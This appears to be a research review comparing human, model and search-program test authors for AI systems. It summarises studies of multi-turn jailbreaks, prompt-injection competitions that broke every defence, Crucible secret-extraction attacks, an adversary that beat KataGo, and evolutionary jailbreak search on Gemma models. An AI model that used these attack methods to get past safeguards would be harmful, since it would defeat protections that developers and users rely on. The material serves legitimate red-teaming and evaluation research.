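Both sets of tests ran similar shares of the code, 85% of lines for the human tests and 88% for the model's. They differed in what they checked, and the patch shows an author exactly what to check. The researchers believe the model's advantage would disappear without the patch, but they measured fault detection only when the model had it. They propose a follow-up in which developers receive the same material as the model.

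For now, the result supports the practical use of models to write a regression test (one that guards against the return of a known bug) when someone fixes a bug. It is not evidence that models find unknown bugs better than people do. Yang and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing that, because people and models saw the same faulty program and neither saw the fix.

### Attacks on defended models

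In security testing, the author is an attacker who tries to make a model do what its developer has tried to prevent. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people attack models defended against harmful requests. These attackers succeeded on more than 70% of the requests, while reported success rates for automated attacks on the same defences were below 10%.

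The people could spread an attack over several messages, whereas the automated attacks used only one. The published collection contains 2,912 messages in 537 conversations, an average of about 5.4 each. Because the attacks differed in both who wrote them and how many messages they used, we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the result. Separating the two effects would also require testing people limited to one message and programs allowed several.

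Panfilov and colleagues remark that people came up with this strategy, which suggests that the idea itself may have been the main human contribution in 2024. Automated auditors such as Petri now routinely hold long conversations, so Li and colleagues' 70% does not measure how far people are ahead of current tools.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks by people and by a program on the same targets. The attacks were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a calendar entry, that an assistant reads while working for someone else. The comparison covered 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence, and the models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

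A fixed set of attacks succeeded in none of the 29 scenarios. A search program that used a language model to revise its attacks succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Participants in an open competition with more than 500 entrants succeeded in all 29, even though the organisers disguised the models' names and didn't tell participants that defences might be in place.

The 100% figure is for all the participants counted as one attacker. If 50 people each had a one in ten chance of breaking a defence, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. Most human submissions failed. In 23 of the 30 defended challenges for which Nasr and colleagues give success rates, fewer than 10% of submissions worked, though these rates use a stricter standard that also required the assistant to finish the user's own task.

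Individual people's results were much closer to the program's. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, or about 22, compared with 20 for the program. The other two did worse than the program. Nasr and colleagues also note that the program had only one run per scenario and that its results varied a good deal between runs, so several runs might have closed much of the gap. However, people as a group needed fewer queries.

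Having many people work independently is useful partly because they try different things. Kohli estimated that a group of people is equivalent to more independent judges than a group of models is, which fits this explanation, although the estimate comes from labelling sentences. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in the program's attacks that was entirely new to the literature or the internet. A similar review of the winning human attacks would help show whether people won because they had new ideas or because many of them tried.

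### Why automation sometimes wins

The main evidence for automation comes from Crucible, a public site where people try to extract secrets from protected language models or make them break their rules. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), staff at Dreadnode, which runs the site, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5% and manual ones 47.6%.

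These are percentages of users who eventually solved a challenge, not of attempts that succeeded. Fewer than 2% of all attempts succeeded. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged 8. If each user had one session of average length, and every attempt had the same chance of success, these percentages imply that about one in 400 automated attempts succeeded, compared with about one in 13 manual attempts. People's individual attempts therefore seem to have been far better.

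Mulla and colleagues also told the two groups apart partly by persistence. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a statistical classifier and two language models for the less obvious cases. A visitor who lost interest after three tries therefore counted as a manual failure. Casual visitors are unlikely to write a script, so the users who automated were probably also more skilled and more determined.

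Differences between the challenges don't seem to explain the result. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30, although often only a few users had tried it. Unusually many users automated the two challenges that no manual user solved (48% on one and 85% on the other), and about half of those who did succeeded.

Successful manual attacks were usually quicker than automated ones, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6. Mulla and colleagues warn against reading much into this difference. People rarely write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes, so they mostly automated the slower ones.

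On Crucible, "automated" means that a person used a program. Of the 347 cases that involved automation, 187 also included manual sessions by the same user. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, and the purely automated ones 76.9%. Mixed cases may have done worse because people who failed by hand then turned to a script. Even in the purely automated cases, a person chose the approach and set up the script. The study is good evidence that people should automate their repeated attempts, but it doesn't compare human authors with models working alone.

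### Do people and models fail on different inputs?

If people's programs fail on different inputs from models' programs, people may also be able to catch errors that models share. In 2026, Almeida and colleagues tested whether the failures differ in this way, using three short programming problems. The human programs were old submissions to a contest site, from before people routinely coded with language models. The other programs came from 14 models, which each wrote up to 2,000 per problem.

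The researchers counted a pair of programs as failing only when both failed on the same test. They divided the average failure rate of single programs by that of pairs, so a higher ratio means the second program helps more. If single programs fail on one test in 10,000, independent failures would give a ratio of 10,000. To compare programs of similar quality, they discarded the least reliable ones until the average failure rate reached a chosen level.

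| Ratio for pairs of programs | 3n+1 (single programs fail on 1 in 10,000) | Factovisors (single programs fail on 1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two model programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| Independent failures | 10,000 | 100,000 |

In both columns, pairs with one program of each kind worked best, though not as well as they would have if the two programs failed independently. In some other groups of programs for 3n+1, mixed pairs did better than they would have with independent failures, which means the covariance was negative.

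Pairing a human program with a model program also mattered. When the researchers pooled all the 3n+1 programs and drew two at random, the ratio was only 561, because many pairs consisted of two human programs with the same fault.

The results varied by problem. On the third problem, Factors and Factorials, two human programs did better than two model programs at the lowest failure rates, with ratios of 2,093 and 1,206. Results at these rates need caution because nearly all the remaining programs are perfect, so one leftover fault can dominate the result.

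The gains were much smaller when unreliable programs were kept. Pairing a model's program with a human one gave ratios of about 2.3 for 3n+1, 8.2 for Factors and Factorials and 15.2 for Factovisors. Pairing two model programs at the highest temperature setting gave ratios of 3.5, about 1.2 and 4.7 for the same problems. A second model program therefore helped more than a human one on 3n+1, if the ratios can be compared even though the single-program failure rates may differ.

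The individual tests suggest why 3n+1 produced such extreme results. Human-written programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, while programs by commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time on the same tests. Each test gives the program two numbers, the first from 1 to 100 and the second from 1 to 50, and the program has to consider all the numbers between them. The first number is larger in exactly 3,725 of the 5,000 possible pairs. This match strongly suggests that many programmers assumed the smaller number would come first.

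Thousands of failed tests may therefore come from a single failure mode. The mostly smaller models that the researchers ran themselves had trouble with the same 3,725 tests, so the oversight isn't unique to people. On Factors and Factorials, the commercial models' programs failed often on 98 of the 99 tests, while people's programs mostly passed. Almeida and colleagues think the models may have got the output format wrong. If so, these failures would also come from one mistake, not from a general difference in how people and models reason.

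This is only indirect evidence about test authors. A person whose program handles an input correctly can probably also supply the correct answer for it, so human answer keys might expose some errors that a model's answer key would repeat. But nobody in the experiment had to think of the inputs, because the tests covered all or nearly all of a fixed range. A programmer may handle numbers in either order out of habit and never write a test for it, and one who forgot about the order will almost certainly not test it either.

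The problems are also short, old and widely discussed online, so the models may have seen solutions to them. Programmers who now work with AI assistants may make mistakes that are more similar to the models' mistakes than the ones in the old submissions are.

### Human-written questions are not always better

When tests measure a model's attitudes rather than its answers to problems, people can't run a correct program to find the right result. Perez's second paper of 2022 came with about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as seeking power and avoiding being switched off. People wrote about a third of them and a model wrote the rest, with spot checks by crowdworkers.

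In 2024, researchers re-examined these questions and found that the human-written and model-written ones gave quite different results. The share of answers showing the tested behaviour differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku's answers appeared power-seeking for 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

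The faults in the model-written questions were often obvious. Some answer options contained hints such as "correct", some questions were missing, and others appeared more than ten times. The answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were reversed. A reversed key turns 12% into 88%, so the most extreme difference may come partly from the key.

The human-written questions had faults too, including confusing wording and narrow coverage of some subjects. A language model graded the quality of all the questions, giving the model-written ones an average of 8.1 out of 10 and the human-written ones 7.2. The grader may have been biased toward the style of another model, although the researchers' own spot checks broadly agreed with its scores. Even the examples that AI researchers had written to show the model what to do averaged 7.5.

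A newer model reduced the difference in results to 2–3 percentage points, but only after the researchers gave it a list of topics taken from the human-written questions. The choice of topics seems to have mattered. The researchers left the list out of their final version because they didn't want to copy the gaps in the human set.

### Which failures have measured support for human authors?

The evidence that people find failures models miss is clearest for faults that a skilled person can find by studying one target. Yang and colleagues gave people and models the same faulty programs and the same single attempt, and people succeeded about twice as often. This result applies to experts who can read the program, and doesn't show that a large group of untrained testers would do as well. The experiment should also be repeated with current models before anyone relies on the size of the gap.

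Good evidence also supports using many people against defences that only a few unusual attacks can break. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition broke every defence in the comparison, including those that stopped the search program. A company that hires one good attacker should not expect the same result, since the best individual beat the program by only about two scenarios. Fair comparisons are hard because people and programs differ so much in speed, cost and number of attempts.

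In 2024, people did much better than programs at attacks that build up over a conversation, but the programs they were compared with could send only one message. People have much less of an advantage at covering many ordinary inputs or trying hundreds of variations on a known idea. For these tasks, a tester may do better by having a person choose the idea and a program carry it out.

None of these experiments covers failures like the car-wash question, which depend on everyday knowledge that people rarely write down. Human authors should be especially useful for finding these failures, and the examples people share online are encouraging. But a fair comparison would also have to count the examples that models could have written and the attempts in which people found no failure.

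## How are test cases collected from people?

In the earlier comparisons, people did best when they could study a particular target or when many of them worked independently. Whether a collection of human-written cases keeps those advantages depends on what the organisers show the writers, what they pay them for and how they check the results.

### Writing against a live model

In adversarial data collection, a writer sees the target's response immediately and can try again. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this procedure on the kind of task that Kohli later gave to his nine judges. The model reads a passage and a statement, then decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

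Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, received a passage and one of the three labels. They wrote a statement to fit the assigned label, then saw the probability that the model gave each label. If the model predicted the assigned label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it predicted a different label, two other people checked the assigned label, and a third settled disagreements. Workers earned a bonus for each statement that fooled the model and passed the check.

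One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The statement follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither".

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the new cases, and sent the workers back to attack it.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
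| Statements that seemed to fool the model | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Statements confirmed to have fooled it | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average attempts per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per confirmed failure | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

Round 3 added news, fiction and other sources. The rate of confirmed failures on Wikipedia passages alone fell to 6.9%. In the last two rounds, the checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent failures, so about half the cases in a suite built without checkers could have been doubtful.

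In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a public website. Writers can also see which words most influenced the model's answer and explain why they think it failed. For a fourth round of the passage task, the team targeted two models with different architectures so that the cases would not be too specific to one model's weaknesses. They expected expert linguists to become essential as easy failures ran out. For hate speech, they hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers.

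The best cost figures come from a randomised experiment by Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, in which 741 workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some tried to fool BERT, a 2018 language model, some tried to fool another model called ELECTRA, and the rest wrote with no model present. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions. Those facing a model got another $0.15 for each question it answered wrongly, so fooling it five times doubled their pay. The project took seven months and about $50,000, including pilots. It produced more than 150,000 questions at roughly 33 cents each, but many fooled no model.

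Live feedback also changed what people asked. Of 1,130 questions written with no model present, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 103 and 182 in a random sample of the same size from workers facing BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that workers noticed BERT was good at answering questions about dates and people, and moved on to other subjects. The shift is useful for finding failures, but it makes the questions less like those people would otherwise ask.

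### Expert questions that current models fail

A model can also filter finished questions. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions from academics and other experts in dozens of subjects. Each question needed one clear answer that a program could mark and that a quick internet search would not reveal. The organisers tried every question on several leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback on the remaining questions, and organisers and experts made the final selection. The organisers credited the question writers as contributors to the paper and, after publication, invited the public to report errors.

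Because the filter used several models, it favoured failures that the models shared. But a model may fail a question because hardly anyone knows the answer. *Adversarial NLI* excluded most such questions by requiring ordinary people to agree on the label. This requirement is more useful for finding mistakes like the one in the car-wash question, which most people can answer and many models couldn't. An exam for experts is better for finding the limits of a model's knowledge.

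### Assigned topics and matched judges

Writers who can attack anything tend to choose familiar subjects or reuse tricks that have already worked. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) therefore used a program to assemble a different assignment at random for each writer. Each assignment specified a rule that the writer should make a Google chatbot break, how aggressive to be, and a type of use to imitate, such as looking for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the assignment could also name a group, such as Black women. The writer chose the topic.

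The 225 writers produced 8,360 conversations in January 2024. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. The organisers paid for time, so nobody earned more by rushing or by repeating an easy trick. Writing took 1,614 hours and judging took 1,622, or about 23 minutes per conversation in total.

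The researchers also matched some participants to the group under attack. Judges from that group considered a rule broken in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for other judges. Writers from the group were no more successful than other writers at making the chatbot break the assigned rule (26% and 29%, a difference that could be due to chance). Their background may still have affected which attacks they thought of, which success rates do not measure.

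Assignments spread the effort evenly over the areas on the organisers' list, but they can't direct writers to failures the organisers never considered. A writer who chooses a topic freely may still happen to find one.

### Competitions and bounties

A competition attracts people the organisers would not have known to hire. In the 2022 contest described in *longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022), each team submitted 100 questions through Dynabench. The winner was the team with the highest share of questions that fooled the model and passed a human check. Under this rule, a team that uses one reliable trick 100 times scores as well as a team that uses 100 different tricks that all work.

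A bounty pays participants for each accepted finding and nothing for failed attempts. It works best if a second report of the same failure mode earns little or nothing, since otherwise participants will keep repeating attacks that have already worked. Someone must decide which reports are duplicates, which depends on how broadly the organiser defines a failure mode. The organiser also has to judge every submission, including the bad ones.

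The organiser sees only the successful attacks that are reported, unless participants work through a system that logs every attempt. Without such a log, ten reports could come from twenty attempts or twenty thousand, so the organiser can't estimate how hard the failures were to find. The organisers of Crucible and the prompt-injection competition kept these logs, so their attempt counts are informative.

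### Cases from real use

Ordinary users find failures without looking for them. Weidinger and colleagues compared three sets of deliberate attacks with real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. One set of attacks was their own, one was collected by Anthropic, and one came from a three-day contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023. When they sorted all the conversations into twenty groups by similarity, three groups contained nearly half of the flagged conversations but hardly any of the attacks.

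| Subject of the conversation | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Chatbot unable to respond | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The attackers were looking for harmful output, whereas users could flag any bad reply, and participants in *STAR* could not upload files. The sets also came from different chatbots, whose writing styles may have affected the grouping. Even so, a developer relying only on attacks like these would have few tests of bad everyday advice, the most common subject of the flagged conversations.

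Some failures spread among users before researchers turn them into a family of test cases, as happened with the car-wash question in 2026. To turn a reported failure into a test, a tester first removes personal details and reproduces the failure with the same model, instructions and tools. They then shorten the input as much as they can while the failure persists, to make the cause easier to see. They write down the correct response, preferably in a form that a program can check. Finally, they vary the details to find out how far the failure extends.

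Test cases drawn from users' incident reports don't depend on what a test author thinks of, but users report only what they notice. Someone who receives a plausible wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong, so incident reports are more likely to cover obvious failures, such as refusals and absurd advice, than errors that only an expert would recognise.

### Tests built from people's programs

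A tester can also use people's existing work without asking anyone to write a test. In July 2025, Ma and colleagues published SAGA, a method in which a model studies programs that people submitted to programming contests. They wanted tests that catch people's varied programming errors as well as the errors typical of models.

The model reads ten correct programs for each problem and looks for precautions in them, such as special handling of the largest allowed number. It also compares wrong programs with the corrected versions that the same people submitted next, looking for inputs on which the two behave differently. It uses these findings to write small scripts that generate test inputs, along with code that checks whether the inputs obey the rules of the problem. A correct program then produces the expected outputs, so they don't depend on the model's own understanding of the problem.

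Ma and colleagues tested SAGA on 270 recent problems with an average of 41 wrong programs each. In the table, the detection rate is the share of wrong programs that the tests caught, and verifier accuracy is the share of problems on which the tests caught every known wrong program. All the methods used DeepSeek-V3 and 50 tests per problem.

| Source of the test inputs | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
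|---|---|---|
| Random generation | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| Correct human programs | 88.0% | 26.1% |
| Wrong human programs and their corrections | 88.2% | 26.7% |
| Both (the full SAGA method) | 90.6% | 32.6% |

SAGA learns from wrong submissions to the same contests that supply the wrong programs used for scoring. If the two sets overlap, part of the gain comes from faults that were already in the submissions SAGA learned from. Overlap can't explain the results in the second row, where the model was given only correct programs and still did much better than random generation.

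Simple human hints helped less. In a separate experiment on AtCoder problems, adding boundary values from human programs to the prompt raised verifier accuracy from 11.30% to 15.06% when the model wrote complete tests. When inputs were generated randomly and a correct program produced the outputs, the same kind of hint raised accuracy from 23.36% to 27.95%. Replacing SAGA's detailed instructions for analysing the programs with a general request to reason step by step lowered verifier accuracy on the 270 problems from 32.6% to 19.1%.

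The method needs a supply of human solutions and at least one program known to be correct. Contest sites have both, but a new product usually has neither. SAGA also failed to detect at least one wrong program on two thirds of the problems.

### Keeping human cases independent of models

People who are paid to write test cases may use a language model to write them. In a small 2023 study, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used one for a summarising task. In a larger follow-up, the share was about 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share roughly in half. The follow-up also found that answers written with a model's help were good but unusually similar, which is a serious drawback when the purpose is to find uncommon cases.

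Both estimates predate current chatbots, and people may use chatbots more or less often to write tests than to summarise. More recently, Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that models had written most of the submissions to their pilot on metaphors. A tester should therefore use the same restrictions and pay writers for their time, so that they gain less from a shortcut. Asking writers how they got their ideas also helps, because using a chatbot to correct grammar does much less harm than asking it for ideas.

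Writers who see a model's suggestions before they begin may produce variations on them, even if they type every word themselves. The simplest precaution is to collect each writer's own ideas first, show any suggestions afterwards, and record which cases came from which stage. The ideas collected first are then independent of the model's suggestions, as are Petri's human-written seeds.

Starting from existing text is not necessarily harmful. Kiela and colleagues asked workers to fool a model that classifies reviews as positive, negative or neutral. Some workers edited a sentence from a real review and others wrote from scratch. The edited sentences were more linguistically varied. Real examples from many people may therefore help workers more than suggestions from one model, although the experiment did not compare the two.

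Crowd workers can also write repetitive test cases when no model is helping them. Purpura and colleagues give the example of requests that all follow the pattern "give a mean prompt that begins with X". Assigning topics, as in *STAR*, makes it harder to reuse one pattern, and so does limiting the number of cases each person writes.

If the developer also trains the target on some of the cases, it should reserve some writers' work entirely for testing, as Nie and colleagues did. Models that had not trained on their data scored about the same on the reserved writers' cases as on the full test set. Models trained on all three rounds of the data scored 3 to 5 percentage points lower on the reserved writers' cases, which suggests they had partly learned the other writers' habits.

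### Selected failures and ageing

A test set that contains only one model's failures makes that model look worse than it is. Kaushik and colleagues' experiment shows how much of this effect comes from selecting failures and how much from people trying to fool the model. The table gives the share of each model's answers that matched the question writer's answer word for word, including those from RoBERTa, which no writer had interacted with.

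| Questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Random sample from writers trying to fool BERT | 29.6% | 28.6% |
| Sample from writers with no model present | 32.5% | 32.7% |

When people tried to fool BERT, its score fell by only about 3 points. Keeping only the successful attempts lowered it by another 30 points, to zero, because every remaining case was one BERT had failed. All three sets use passages on which BERT had failed at least once, so even the score in the last row understates its performance on passages in general.

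RoBERTa did almost as badly on the questions that BERT got wrong, so most of those failures were probably not specific to BERT. But people checked only about a fifth of the questions, and any model will fail a question whose recorded answer is wrong or unclear. In the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, people checked every failure in the test set, but RoBERTa did better. BERT scored zero on those cases by design, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, scored 47.6%, compared with 33% for guessing. How much a set exaggerates one model's weakness therefore has to be measured for each set, by testing models that were not used to select it.

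*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that adversarial cases can give rare events too much weight, and that writers may concentrate on a few properties of the target model. This matters when developers train models on these cases. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, BERT models trained on questions written to fool BERT did significantly worse on 9 of 12 outside datasets than models trained on questions written without a model present.

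Chance also affects which cases a filter keeps. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and a model always fails 400 of them and answers each of the other 600 correctly 80% of the time. If the model gets one try at each question, the filter will keep the 400 it always fails and about 120 others it missed by chance. If the same model then answers those 520 questions again, it will get about 18% right. The rise from 0% to 18% would look like progress even though the model hadn't changed. Testing the model on each question several times before accepting the question reduces this effect.

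A test set becomes outdated much faster when models really improve. The best reported score on *Humanity's Last Exam* rose from 13.4% in early 2025, on the text-only questions, to 61.4% in September 2026. The two results may not cover exactly the same questions, but this is unlikely to explain a 48-point rise. The best model now correctly answers most of the questions that every leading model once got wrong, so those questions reveal little about what it still gets wrong. Some of the rise could also come from models having seen published questions during training. Phan and colleagues kept some questions private to check for this.

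A developer can keep the old cases to check that corrected failures don't return, but to find new failures, people have to write new cases against current models. *DynaSent* (2020), a set of sentences for testing whether models recognise positive and negative opinions, starts another round when a model matches the estimated human score. A tester can also keep a random sample of everything the writers submitted, including cases the target got right. That sample won't become outdated as quickly as the selected failures, and running it on each new model shows how often the writers' attempts succeed.

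## Can a search program find cases that neither models nor people write?

People and language models usually begin a test case with an idea of what might go wrong. A search program needs only a score for the target's responses. It uses the score to decide which changes to an input to keep. The search can therefore find failures that nobody had thought of, provided the score rises as the inputs get closer to causing a failure.

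### Ways to search

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program large numbers of random or randomly altered inputs. It suits ordinary software because a crash is clearly a failure, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. Researchers have also developed statistical methods for estimating how many failures fuzzing has not yet found. But chatbots rarely crash, so someone has to decide whether each answer is wrong, and random changes to a question mostly add typing errors.

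*Metamorphic testing* doesn't need an answer key. The tester changes a question in a way that should leave the correct answer the same, and counts a failure if the target's answer changes. In the car-wash question, for example, the user has to drive whether or not the question mentions the distance. Models moved towards "drive" when experimenters hid the distance, so a program that deletes numbers and compares the replies could have flagged the problem without knowing the right answer. The method misses any error that appears both before and after the change. Changing 100 metres to 50, for instance, would have revealed nothing, because a model that says "walk" both times is consistent.

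*Evolutionary search* keeps the best inputs found so far and alters or combines them to make new ones. If it kept only the highest scorers, it could end up with many versions of one trick. MAP-Elites sorts inputs into the cells of a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) applied this method to attacks on chatbots, with cells defined by the type of trick, the way of disguising the text and the length. A new attack is compared only with the one already in its cell, so a mediocre attack of a rare kind can survive and lead to better ones. The grid guarantees variety only in the features the tester chose.

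### A weakness in Go programs

The clearest example of a search finding something that both programs and people had missed comes from the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program searches possible continuations before it moves. It plays better with more search steps per move.

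Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program whose only goal was to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary's network started with random values and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. It could query KataGo's network for its response to a position, but had no access to the network's internal values. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program, so it first played early versions from KataGo's training and moved to later ones when it won often enough.

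The first adversary won 99.9% of its games on a technicality, against KataGo playing without search. KataGo estimated that it was far ahead and passed its turn. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and the formal scoring rules for computer Go gave the adversary the win. The team then stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary.

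This adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With ten million steps, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs.

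People could learn the adversary's attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, was a strong amateur player. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* placed him one level below the top amateur ranking. He studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Other people have since used the same attack on several Go programs.

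KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Most of those players were probably trying to improve their Go, not to break the program, so a determined group might have found it. Still, Pelrine's success suggests that people lacked the idea more than the skill, since a person could easily use the attack once a computationally intensive search had found it.

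### Why self-play missed it

Self-play is an almost pure case of a test author and a target with the same blind spots, because KataGo plays both sides of the games that test it. This miss was due to which positions came up in those games. It can't have come from wrong answer keys, which account for many of the misses in model-written software tests, because the rules of Go determine who won.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that ring-shaped groups were very rare in its training, though probably not completely absent. The network therefore evaluated them by rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for rings. Self-play may also have hidden the error, because if both sides wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it.

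Other Go programs trained in a similar way have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which even the best human players almost never beat. Letting KataGo practise against one of these programs would probably not have solved the problem, because they learned by the same method, even though other developers built them.

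The adversary had much the same network and training method as KataGo. It differed mainly in that it was trained to beat one fixed opponent and started without what KataGo had learned. The goal a test-writing model is trained for can therefore matter more than how closely its design resembles the target's.

### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 steps, still by capturing rings.

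*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version of this repair and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other trained a new Go program with a transformer, a different type of neural network. The table shows how often an adversary trained against each repaired program won when that program used 65,536 search steps per move.

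| Repair | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A transformer network | 78% |

The first two repairs did help, since the original adversary had won 82% of games against the unrepaired KataGo even at a million steps. The transformer program is weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, so its result is harder to compare, but the result does make the type of network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues say a likely remaining cause is training against an identical opponent. *Beyond the Board*, the research group's summary, also leaves open the possibility that something in the game itself is responsible.

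Testing only with old attacks would have made the repairs look much better than they were. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, but it lost 42% of its games to a new adversary trained against its final version. Training that adversary took about a quarter of the computing spent on the defended program. After fixing a failure, testers should therefore rerun the saved cases and also run a new search on the repaired system.

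Most of the successful new attacks still used rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People would call these variants one failure mode, because they find them about equally easy to defend against. But learning to handle some of them gave KataGo little protection against the rest.

One adversary found a different weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. This won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps, but worked less well with more search. To encourage exploration, the team had started this adversary from an early, less specialised version of the original. Another adversary with the same starting point went back to rings. When a search is rewarded only for winning, the reward does little to push it towards a second weakness once it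 has found one that works.

Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but calls the underlying problem "still unsolved" because there are too many combinations to cover with examples.

### Evolutionary search on four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used MAP-Elites to compare how well four generations of Google's Gemma models resist harmful requests. The program combined 400 requests from a published collection with six kinds of trick and six ways of writing the text, most of which disguise it. For each combination of trick, way of writing and subject, it kept the attack with the highest score. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies. Each Gemma model went through three runs of about 10,000 attempts.

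| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests that drew a harmful reply | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Kept attacks that drew a harmful reply | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Kept attacks that drew any reply except a refusal | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. The differences are not statistically significant, because with three runs per model, two equally resistant models would differ this consistently by chance one time in ten.

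The rise from the first row to the second overstates what evolution contributed. The grid has 288 cells, so each kept attack is the best of roughly 35 attempts on average, while the program sent each original request only once. A fairer comparison would give random combinations the same number of attempts.

Attacks kept for one generation drew harmful replies from another only 1.4–7.9% of the time. On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, attacks from other generations worked less often than the original requests. This comparison is rough because the attacks and the original requests cover the subjects in different proportions, but the search seems to have found weaknesses specific to each model. A tester would therefore have to repeat the search for each new model.

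People had supplied the requests, tricks and disguises, so the program could find new combinations of them but no new kind of trick. The Go adversary had more freedom because it could play any legal sequence of moves.

### How the score limits the search

When a language model proposes the variations in a search, they can follow the same patterns as the tests it writes directly, which may be why Nasr and colleagues saw no entirely new strategy in their program's attacks. Mitra avoided this by having ordinary code make the variations, but still used a language model as the judge. A larger model agreed with 34 of the 46 "harmful" verdicts it checked. Both judges were Llama 3.1 models, so they may also make the same errors, which this check would miss.

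A weak judge does more damage in a search than in a fixed suite. If the judge misses a failure in a fixed suite, the reply is still on record and a better judge can find it later. A search gives such a failure a low score and usually discards the input. It also favours inputs that the judge wrongly marks as failures, so the final collection may contain an unusually high share of false alarms.

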